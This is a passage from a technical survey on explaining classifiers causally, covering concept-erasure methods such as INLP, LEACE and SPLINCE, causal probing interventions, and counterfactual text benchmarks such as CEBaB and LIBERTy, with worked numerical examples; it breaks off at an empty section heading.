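Replacing a working classifier with a bottleneck model can reduce detection rates. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on bird photographs and online payments, allowing false alarms in 5% of negative cases. The bottleneck model detected 67% of warblers and 47% of frauds, while the original neural networks detected 79% and 63%.

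DiConStruct therefore keeps the original classifier and trains a second model to predict its scores. The second model also predicts the concepts and connects them to the score through a causal graph, which experts or a discovery algorithm must supply. Each variable in the graph depends on a weighted sum of its causes and, for concepts, a term computed from the input. The weights are either the same for every input or vary between inputs, depending on the version.

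Moreira and colleagues measure fidelity as one minus the average absolute difference between the two scores:

| Copy | Birds | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model trained as a copy | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Plain network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| DiConStruct, same weights for all inputs | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, varying weights | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The version in the last row, which looks best, receives the original's score as an input, as Moreira and colleagues acknowledge, so it only needs to copy that score. The concept values in the bird explanations were only about 75% accurate.

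Dominici and colleagues point out in their paper on graph models that high fidelity doesn't establish that the copy works the same way as the original. Suppose a copy of the network in the first section's bicycle table gives the high score of 0.9 to photographs with a car instead of those with a bicycle, and 0.1 to the rest. The two agree on 900 of the thousand photographs and differ by 0.8 on the other 100, so the copy's fidelity is 92%. Yet adding a car to a photograph raises the copy's score by 0.8 without changing the original's.

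Moreira and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the concepts are complete and have no unmeasured common causes. "Bicycle" would then have to be on the list. They also train the concepts' input terms to be statistically independent, since dependence would suggest a missing cause. But a network can learn to produce independent terms even if the concepts share a hidden cause.

Their fidelity figures compare scores on unedited inputs. To test the causal part of the explanation, an analyst would have to add or remove a concept in the input, rerun both models and compare how much their scores change.

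## Erasing a concept from a model's internal activations

Many concepts in language can't be removed from the input text. For example, nobody can write a sentence whose words have no part of speech. Researchers who study language models therefore often leave the input alone and remove the concept from the model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) states the inference behind this approach. If removing a concept makes a model worse at its task, the model was using the concept. If the removal makes little difference, the concept contributed little to the model's predictions.

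The inference assumes that the removal leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, which is hard to achieve when the concept has correlates.

### Removing one direction at a time

Elazar and colleagues removed concepts with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. An analyst first trains a linear probe for the concept. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, the analyst then replaces every activation vector x with

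x′ = x − (w · x) w

This makes w · x′ zero for every input, so the probe's output is the same for all of them. Other directions may still predict the concept, so the analyst trains a new probe on x′, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe is more accurate than guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors that a linear classifier could sort into male-biased and female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still sort 85% of the words correctly. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the model might still use a concept that INLP has "erased".

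Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. They erased a concept from the activations that feed BERT's final word-prediction step and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, BERT was right about 94% of the time, because the words were visible in the input in this test.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
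|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

In the last row, a probe detects the start of a phrase far better than guessing would, but removing that information does no harm.

The last column is a control in which Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, because almost any damage to the activations makes predictions worse. Removing part of speech hurts predictions clearly more than removing random directions. The result for grammatical role is harder to interpret, because BERT has only 768 activations per word at this point, and removing any 738 directions leaves only 30.

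In another control, they gave the model the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the prediction step. Word accuracy rose to 97% with part of speech restored, which they took as evidence that the removal had been selective. It reached only 74% for grammatical role, so INLP must have removed other information too.

### Erasing with the smallest possible change

INLP often removes more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens et al., 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. The single projection hid the concept from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed other relationships between words less.

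Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove why one projection is enough. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the concept and every activation. Many projections satisfy the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, in mean square:

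r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])

Here W = (Σxx^½)⁺ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣxz, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. For a single concept and activations centred on zero, the formula reduces to the filter and pattern from the section on image probes:

r(x) = x − pattern × (filter · x) / (filter · pattern)

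The filter estimates how much of the concept is present, and LEACE subtracts that much of the pattern. The guarantee covers every linear classifier trained with a convex loss, including all the usual ones. For concepts with continuous values, it covers least-squares regression. An analyst needs only activations and concept labels to apply LEACE.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to repeat the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 directions, while LEACE removed only 17. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so an analyst's conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech would depend on the method.

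Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of larger language models. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, spectral attribute removal, raised it to 3.24. They conclude that the older method would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may overestimate it too, if erasing part of speech also removes some of its correlates.

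### How erasure credits the wrong concept

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take again a layer with two activations, z for cars and y for bicycles, both with variance one and with a correlation of 0.8. The filter for cars is (1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0.8), so LEACE gives:

r(z, y) = (z, y) − z × (1, 0.8) = (0, y − 0.8z)

Var(y − 0.8z) = 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36

Suppose a bicycle classifier's score is y. The classifier ignores cars, but erasing the car concept changes its score to y − 0.8z, which has 36% of the original variance. If z and y are normally distributed, the score changes sign for about 30% of photographs. An analyst following the logic of amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses cars.

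INLP would do even more damage. A least-squares probe for cars puts all its weight on z, so the first round removes only z. But y still predicts cars, so the second round removes y as well and leaves the classifier with nothing to use.

The two controls don't reveal the mistake. Suppose the layer also has 766 unrelated activations of variance one, for a total of 768. Removing a random direction changes the bicycle score by 1/768 in mean square, or about 0.001, compared with 0.64 for erasing cars. If the analyst instead restores the car labels and retrains the classifier, the classifier can add 0.8z to the remaining y − 0.8z and recover y completely. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use the restored labels to make up for the loss of other properties.

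A better eraser with the same guarantee would not help. The correct result is (0, y), but the guarantee rules it out because a linear probe can still predict cars from y. Every linear eraser that satisfies the guarantee must map the pattern (1, 0.8) to zero, which leaves only the information in y − 0.8z. As with the pattern, this would be correct if y were the car's shadow.

### Failure under favourable conditions

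Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that removal can fail even when a probe has no need to use correlates. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The activations are fixed and consist of separate concept features and task features.
- The concept features alone are enough for a linear probe to predict the concept perfectly.
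- For the examples closest to that probe's boundary, the task features also predict the concept.
- The probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

The first two assumptions favour the probe, since under them task features can't make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe still gives those features weight because they widen the margin.

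Four invented photographs illustrate the proof. Each has a car feature p and a bicycle feature m. The photographs with cars are at (p, m) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without cars are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only p classifies all four correctly, and the nearest ones are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe with equal weights, (0.71, 0.71), also classifies all four correctly, and each is at distance 1.41 from its boundary. Max-margin training therefore selects the second probe, which also uses the bicycle feature.

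Removing that direction replaces m with (m − p)/2. A bicycle classifier that relied only on m now also depends on cars. The remaining direction still carries some information about cars, so INLP removes that direction too, and both features are gone. According to the theorem, the first round of INLP in general irreversibly corrupts the task features, and enough further rounds can destroy them.

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues first made classifiers that did not use the concept, by training each one on data in which the concept had only one value. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, with negation words such as "nobody" as the concept. Others detected whether a tweet mentioned another user, with the author's gender as the concept, or whether its sentiment was positive, with the author's race as the concept. The researchers then kept the classifiers fixed and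 ran INLP on data with different correlations between task and concept.

A good removal method should not have affected these classifiers. Instead, the tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy, and the contradiction classifier fell to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. Because of that exception, the number of removed directions can't explain the contradiction classifier's collapse. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that this classifier used negation words.

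Stopping early does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues also built a synthetic task in which the classifier detects number words and the concept is sentence length, which they could edit directly in the text. When task and concept labels agreed for 80% of sentences, accuracy began to drop in the 27th removal iteration. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

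### Keeping a known correlate

If the analyst knows the confounder, one option is to train the model to forget the concept while remembering the confounder. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, consider a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. An analyst wants to know whether it uses adjectives, but the politician under discussion influences both the choice of adjectives and the rest of the text. CausaLM continues BERT's training with two extra tasks, one for the politician and one for adjectives:

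loss = loss on BERT's own tasks + loss(politician) − λ × loss(adjectives)

The minus sign makes the adjective task adversarial. A classifier learns to detect adjectives from the activations, while BERT's weights change to make this harder. The politician task keeps information about the politician in the activations. The estimated effect of adjectives is the average absolute difference in class probabilities between a model with the original BERT and one with the altered version.

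CausaLM needs labels for the concept and every confounder, as well as a causal graph that identifies the confounders. It doesn't need edited texts, although Feder and colleagues created some to check their estimates, for example by deleting all adjectives from product reviews. They report that INLP, which doesn't control for confounders, tends to overestimate effects.

The two extra tasks can conflict. In the example with cars and bicycles, activations that preserve y also preserve information about cars, so the result depends on λ. Kumar and colleagues prove that adversarial training can also favour activations that retain the concept, even when a probe is no more accurate than it would be after a successful removal. In their tests on tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifiers' reliance on the concept. CausaLM applies adversarial training before the classifier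 learns its task, which avoids a direct conflict with that task. But it then compares two separately trained models, so any other differences between them add to the estimated effect.

In their work on fairness, Ravfogel and colleagues refined INLP to control for the task label in a simpler way. They trained each probe on examples from only one class, such as the biographies of nurses, so that the probe couldn't use differences between professions to predict gender. For the four photographs, this means training a car probe only on those with m = 1. They differ only in p, so INLP removes p and leaves m intact.

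The same adjustment works for LEACE in the earlier calculation. Among photographs with the same value of y, the covariances with cars are (0.36, 0), and an eraser based on them correctly returns (0, y). However, the adjustment requires labels for the correlate and enough examples in which the correlate and the concept do not go together. The adjusted eraser also loses the guarantee, since a probe can still use bicycles to predict cars.

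Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep the guarantee and add a second constraint. They call their method SPLICE, though later work such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) calls it SPLINCE. If y is the label of a task worth preserving, the projection P must satisfy

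PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy

Among the projections that do, SPLINCE is the one that changes the activations least. It needs labels for both the concept and the task.

Preserving the covariance does not correct the false result for cars. Solving the two constraints for that example gives:

r(z, y) = (0.8, 1) × (y − 0.8z) / 0.36

The bicycle score becomes 2.78 × (y − 0.8z). Its covariance with y is back to 1, but it has the same sign as after LEACE, so it still changes sign on the same 30% of photographs. The mean squared change in the score is 1.78, compared with 0.64 after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation after the projection.

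LEACE and SPLINCE can give different results when the model stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested how strongly Meta's Llama models favour "he" over "she" after sentences about professions. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as nurses being women, but keep factual information, such as waitresses being women. Both methods largely removed the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, one unit on the factual scale originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. This factor fell to 12.1 with LEACE and rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE. The increase may be the same kind of amplification as in the bicycle score. In Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

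### Replacing a value instead of erasing it

An analyst can also change a concept's value in the activations, for example from singular to plural. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with erasure. They used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The intervention should change the grammatical number of the subject but not that of the nearby noun.

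To check this, they trained separate validation probes for the two properties, on data sampled so that the properties were independent. Completeness measures how close the probe for the subject comes to the intended result. After a replacement, this means full confidence in the new value, and after an erasure, equal probabilities for singular and plural. Selectivity measures how little the probe for the other noun changes. Both range from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

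reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are the scores for BERT's final layer, with each method's settings chosen for the highest reliability:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
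| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. FGSM changes the activations in the direction that most increases a nonlinear probe's confidence in the concept's new value. Canby and colleagues conclude that replacement is more reliable than erasure. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear replacement methods did best.

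For confounding, selectivity is the more relevant score, and the two erasure methods score slightly higher on it. AlterRep's lead comes from its completeness score. Low completeness also doesn't prove that information about the subject remains, because a validation probe may make confident but random predictions on activations unlike any it was trained on. Canby and colleagues suspect this kind of problem because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural.

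A selectivity score would expose the error in the car example, because erasing cars would visibly disturb a validation probe for bicycles. However, it works only for labelled properties, and the validation data must contain enough exceptions to make the properties independent. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B. Its own replacement method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM in all but one of the grammatical tests.

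Another way to get a realistic replacement value is to take it from a second input. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed, starts with a base sentence and a source sentence that has a different value of the concept. It swaps only the part of the activations that lies along a few learned directions, the columns of V:

new activations = base + VVᵀ (source − base)

Training adjusts V until the model's output is what it should be if the base sentence had the source's value. If the base is "the boy with the keys" and the source is "the boys with the keys", the verb should change from "locks" to "lock". Canby and colleagues note that training such swaps requires minimal pairs, which are inputs identical except for the concept. AlterRep and the erasure methods need only labels.

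Minimal pairs remove the correlation from the data, but the search for V can reintroduce the error. Suppose two photographs differ only in cars and have activations (z, y) and (z + 1, y). Swapping all the activations leaves the bicycle score at y, correctly showing no effect. But if the analyst expects cars to raise the score and trains V to produce that result, the search can find the direction (0.71, 0.71). Swapping along it adds 0.5 to both activations, so the bicycle score rises even though the photographs contain the same bicycles. Comparing this result with a swap of all the activations would reveal the mistake.

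## Pairs of texts that differ in one concept

Minimal pairs can also be used to test explanation methods. Running the model on both texts of a pair shows how much the concept changes the output. The analyst can then give an explanation method only the first text, use it to estimate the change, and measure the error. Goyal and colleagues did this with images that a program could redraw, but for ordinary text, somebody has to write the second version.

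Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had crowdworkers edit restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit changed the reviewer's opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, a worker might turn a complaint about a rude waiter into praise for a friendly one and leave the comments on the lobster and the décor as they were. The edits expanded the collection from 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged the aspects of every text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority judged the edited aspect as the editor had intended.

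### Grading an estimated effect

Let x be a review, x′ its edited version, and f the probabilities a classifier gives to the possible ratings. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of the edit is then:

ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

The result is a vector with one entry per rating. CaCE is the average of these vectors over many reviews. Strictly, ICaCE compares x with what the same diner would have written after a different experience. An editor can only guess at that, so the difference for a written pair is an estimate of ICaCE.

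Abraham and colleagues compare each method's estimate with this vector in three ways. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, compares only their directions, and the norm difference compares only their lengths. The L2 distance, the ordinary distance between two points, depends on both. Later papers average the three measures.

Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into bad, fair and good, and an edit changes its probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The true effect is (−0.4, 0, 0.4), and three wrong estimates would have these errors:

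| Estimate | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0, 0.2), half the size | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| (0, −0.4, 0.4), wrong class loses | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.36 |
| (0.4, 0, −0.4), reversed | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.04 |

### A simple baseline

Abraham and colleagues tested TCAV, INLP, CausaLM and the unadjusted difference in output, among other methods. They also included a baseline that requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. To estimate the effect of better service, this baseline replaces x′ with another diner's review that has the aspect labels the edited review should have, such as good food, good ambiance and good service.

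Statisticians call this matching. The first section's bicycle table used the same adjustment, where comparing only photographs with a bicycle removed the bicycle's influence. The matched review has the right opinions, but it may be about pizza instead of lobster and written in another style. These differences add noise to the estimate for a single review, and they bias the average if they are correlated with the aspect under study.

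With BERT as the classifier, this baseline best captured both the direction and the size of the effects, though INLP tied with it on cosine distance. The only other method to match the best result on any measure was the S-Learner, which fits a regression to predict the classifier's output from the aspect labels, then changes one label and recomputes the prediction.

Part of the baseline's advantage comes from receiving the edit's target value. TCAV, INLP and CausaLM don't receive it, so they give the same estimate for turning praise of the food into criticism as for removing any mention of the food. In the workers' own ratings, the first change lowers a review's score by 1.84 stars and the second by only 1.02. INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing a concept.

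The pairs also show what the classifier learned. Turning criticism of an aspect into praise had these average effects, in stars:

| Aspect | Workers' ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two as well aligned, but BERT reacts about 40% too strongly to service and ambiance. This may be because good service goes with good food in the training reviews, so BERT treats praise for the service as evidence about the food. A correct explanation of BERT should report the larger numbers, since they are the effects on its output.

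### Edits written by a language model

Crowdworkers are expensive, and an analyst who wants to explain a classifier usually has no edited texts. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and keep the confounding aspects fixed. They also trained a smaller model, T5, on the workers' edits. They compared both approaches with several ways of finding a matching review.

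Most of the matching methods use an encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector, and pick the review with the most similar vector among those with the target value. Gat and colleagues trained one encoder specifically for matching. Training pulled the vector of the review with the rude waiter towards ChatGPT's version with a friendly waiter and towards other reviews with the right aspect labels. It pushed the vector away from edits that changed the wrong aspect, such as removing the décor, and from reviews whose other aspects differed.

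These are the average errors over five classifiers and 24 kinds of edit. The last column averages the estimates from ten generated or matched texts.

| Source of the second text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on the workers' edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match, encoder trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
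| Match, predicted aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match, general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Match, encoder trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the target value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits clearly did better than matches. T5 also did better than ChatGPT, but its lead is less impressive because it was trained on the same kind of edits that were used as the correct answers.

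Using more matches averages out their irrelevant differences, but each additional match resembles the original less. With the specially trained encoder, the error was lowest at about 20 matches and rose back to its starting level at about 100. When the researchers added the workers' own edits to the candidates, the error with one match fell to 0.09 for that encoder. The encoder can therefore find a good counterfactual when one is available, but an ordinary collection of reviews rarely contains one. Matching is still attractive for large jobs because it is up to a thousand times faster than generating counterfactuals.

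Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4 rewrote tweets to suggest a writer of a certain age, gender or job, for example by mentioning work in the fields for a farmer. It also wrote the reference edits, as the researchers acknowledge. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method and 0.66 for random tweets with the target value. Matching was at a disadvantage because its candidates were always about a different topic from the original tweet.

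### A causal model that writes the texts

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits only approximate what a changed concept would have produced. They therefore wrote structural causal models of their own and made a language model the last equation, the one that turns concepts into text. The second version of each text then follows from known rules. They built three data sets, with texts of about 300 to 350 words:

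| Data set | Text | Label to predict | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with the personnel department | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A patient's post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | An applicant's personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

In the violence and CV data, the concepts cause the label. In the disease data, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom leaves the true disease unchanged.

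GPT-4o writes every text at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. With random sampling, the two versions of a CV could differ completely for reasons unrelated to the concept. But temperature zero alone would produce only one generic CV for each combination of concept values, so Toker and colleagues add two inputs, a template and a persona. The template is an outline that Gemini 1.5 Pro usually derived from a real text. The persona supplies personal details, such as a family anecdote. Both vary between applicants but stay the same across the two versions of one applicant's CV, as a noise term should.

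The CV data follow these equations, where u1 to u6 are random noise:

```
education    = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + u1
status       = 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + u2
experience   = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + u3
volunteering = 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + u4
certificates = 0.15 × (education + experience) + u5
quality      = 0.3 × (education + volunteering
                      + certificates + experience) + u6
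```

Each concept takes numerical values, and the model rounds each result to the nearest allowed value. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Socioeconomic status, experience and quality run from 0 to 2, and volunteering and certificates are 0 or 1.

### One applicant, step by step

One applicant in the CV data is a 41-year-old Black woman with a high-school education, nine years of experience in digital marketing and a low socioeconomic status. Her codes are 0 for race, gender, education and status, and 1 for age and experience. She mentions no volunteering or certificates. In the published pair, her status changes from low to medium, and the counterfactual is computed using Pearl's three steps.

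The first step, abduction, recovers the noise values that produced the original case. We would have to infer them for a real applicant, but the researchers drew these values themselves and can look them up. The published example omits them, so we assume u2 = 0.1, u3 = 0.2, u4 = −0.3, u5 = 0.1 and u6 = 0, which reproduce her codes.

The second step, action, replaces the equation for status with status = 1. The third step, prediction, recomputes the concepts downstream of status with the same noise. Volunteering is the only concept that depends directly on status, and its new value is 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = 0, the same as before, so quality doesn't change either. GPT-4o then writes the CV again from the new status and the same template and persona.

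Both versions include an anecdote in which she pauses a family dinner to explain a new way of testing advertisements. The second refers to a medium socioeconomic background instead of a low one. But it also includes claims that she has led teams and increased client engagement, which are not in the first version and do not follow from the equations. If a classifier scores the second CV higher, the leadership claim may be the reason.

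Toker and colleagues count such additions as part of the effect by definition, because they treat GPT-4o as the equation that produces the text. Setting the temperature to zero makes the additions reproducible but not relevant to socioeconomic status. Human annotators still found the pairs fairly convincing, giving them 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both texts, though only 4.1 for the CVs.

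### Direct and total effects

Suppose we give the same applicant a doctorate. Her noise terms stay the same, but the answer depends on whether the other concepts may respond:

| | Original | Doctorate, other concepts fixed | Doctorate, other concepts recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Experience | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteering | 0 | 0 | 1 |
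| Certificates | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0 (not recommended) | 1 (potential hire) | 2 (recommended) |

Changing education while holding the other concepts fixed gives us its direct effect. If we let the other concepts change in response, we get its total effect, which includes the doctorate's effects through experience, volunteering and certificates. The same distinction applies to a classifier that reads the resulting CVs. Goyal and colleagues defined CaCE as a direct effect, and CEBaB's editors also tried to keep everything else the same. LIBERTy measures total effects but still calls them CaCE and ICaCE.

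The difference between direct and total effects matters most for concepts such as race. In LIBERTy's equations, race affects quality only through education. Changing the applicant's race code from 0 to 3 (from Black to Asian) gives her a master's degree if u1 = 0, since 0.4 × (3 + 1 + 0) = 1.6 rounds to 2. A classifier that uses only education would then rate her differently, so race has a total effect on its rating but no direct effect. Someone checking whether the classifier treats two applicants who differ only in race differently needs the direct effect.

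Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o is unusually insensitive to demographic concepts, which they attribute to training that discourages bias. They measure sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

| Concept changed in the CV | Effect on GPT-4o's output | Effect on the label in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Age | 0.36 | 0.91 |
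| Education | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Volunteering | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Certificates | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o also responds weakly to education, volunteering and certificates, so its insensitivity isn't specific to demographics. Because the effects of race and gender are total effects, a weak response to education would also reduce them. In the violence data, race had a larger effect on GPT-4o's output (0.72) than on any other model's output or on the true label (0.48). These numbers therefore give little support to the explanation based on bias training.

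An analyst can ask a language model to edit a text for either kind of effect. Gat and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's description of a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and asked it to make the cough milder. For the direct effect, they told it to keep the other two symptoms the same. For the total effect, they told it that the cough could influence the sore throat. GPT-4 eased the sore throat in one of its two published replies to the total-effect prompt and largely ignored the possibility in the other. The researchers warn that a model may make such changes less often than they would really occur.

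### Scoring the order of effects

LIBERTy's error distance is the average of the three distances. LIBERTy also scores whether a method ranks effects in the right order, which is useful for methods whose numbers have no natural scale. This score builds on what Gat and colleagues call order-faithfulness, which requires a method to rank one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect.

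For two changes to the same text, let e1 and e2 be the true effect vectors and m1 and m2 the method's estimates. Then:

order-faithfulness = share of classes in which e1 − e2 and m1 − m2 have the same sign

Suppose a doctorate raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.3 and a certificate by 0.1. A method that estimates 0.05 and 0.02 greatly underestimates both effects but still gets the full score for that class. Toker and colleagues average the score over classes, texts and pairs of changes.

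They don't report what guessing would score, but it would be 0.5 if there were no ties. If a method draws both estimates at random from the same distribution, either order is equally likely. Swapping the estimates reverses the sign of m1 − m2, so the method gets the sign right half the time.

Ties can push it lower. If a difference of zero counts as correct only when the true difference is also zero, and if a share t of the true differences and a share s of the estimated ones are zero at random, then:

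chance = ts + (1 − t)(1 − s)/2

With no true ties and half the estimates tied, chance falls to 0.25. The paper doesn't state how the benchmark treats ties.

### Matching comes out ahead

Toker and colleagues applied the explanation methods to five models. They had trained three of them (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) on 1,500 texts from each data set, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o received only instructions. The matching methods averaged the three best matches from 500 further texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the generated counterfactuals.

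| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match, DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

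The last row covers only the three trained models on one data set. In those same cases, generated counterfactuals average 0.59 and 0.47, barely better than LEACE. The best matching method gets 0.29 and 0.79.

LEACE may have done badly for reasons unrelated to erasure in general. It sets a concept to its average level, whereas the answer key sets a symptom to a particular level, such as absent. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers also fitted the erasers to activations from each model's final layer but applied them at its embedding layer, where the text enters. If so, the guarantee that Belrose and colleagues proved doesn't apply.

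Generated counterfactuals scored 0.49, so they appear to order effects no better than chance. Ties probably explain part of this low score. With Llama on the disease data, generated counterfactuals scored only 0.10. Random estimates could score that low only if about 80% of them were tied (assuming no true ties). A small edit to a long forum post may often leave Llama's output unchanged, which would produce ties. With DeBERTa, whose probabilities should respond more smoothly, generated counterfactuals scored 0.59 on average.

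Either way, the result conflicts with the practical message of a theorem by Gat and colleagues. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while methods that use only observed data can fail to be order-faithful if there is a hidden confounder. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce the same prediction on average as a real intervention, which may not hold for a language model's edits.

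The matching scores also lack a useful baseline. Even a random CV from someone with a doctorate reflects how doctorates generally affect the classifier's output, so random matching could score above 0.5. Toker and colleagues didn't test random matching, so we can't tell how much of a score of 0.64 comes from finding similar texts.

For explanations of a model as a whole, they ranked the concepts by average effect and measured the share of concept pairs in the right order. The best matching method scored about 0.84, and generated counterfactuals scored about 0.6. A method that combines CAVs with ConceptSHAP, which divides credit for a model's performance among the concepts, scored between 0.33 and 0.45 on the three data sets. This is no better than ranking the seven concepts at random, which scores 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.16.

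### A puzzle about the best method

The winning method matches texts using an encoder trained to predict the label. In the CEBaB test with a single match, this approach did no better than random matching. There is reason to expect this, because such an encoder places texts with similar labels close together. If the original CV is weak, its nearest neighbour with a doctorate will tend to be another weak CV. The classifier will rate the two about the same, so the estimated effect of the doctorate will be too close to zero.

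Toker and colleagues suggest that this encoder learns features relevant to the task and therefore finds more meaningful neighbours. They describe their results as similar to the earlier ones, but the two studies' results for this method conflict. LIBERTy's texts are longer and its estimates average three matches. These differences may explain the reversal, but nobody has tested whether they do.

The size of the lead also depends on the model being explained. The encoder is a version of DeBERTa trained to predict the label, and it works best for explaining another DeBERTa trained on the same task, with an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88. For GPT-4o, it scores 0.48 and 0.70, only slightly better than matching on concept probabilities (0.52 and 0.68). For Llama, it performs about as well as the general sentence encoder. Someone explaining a large language model can't expect to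 get the average scores in the table.

### Why generated edits win one test and lose the other

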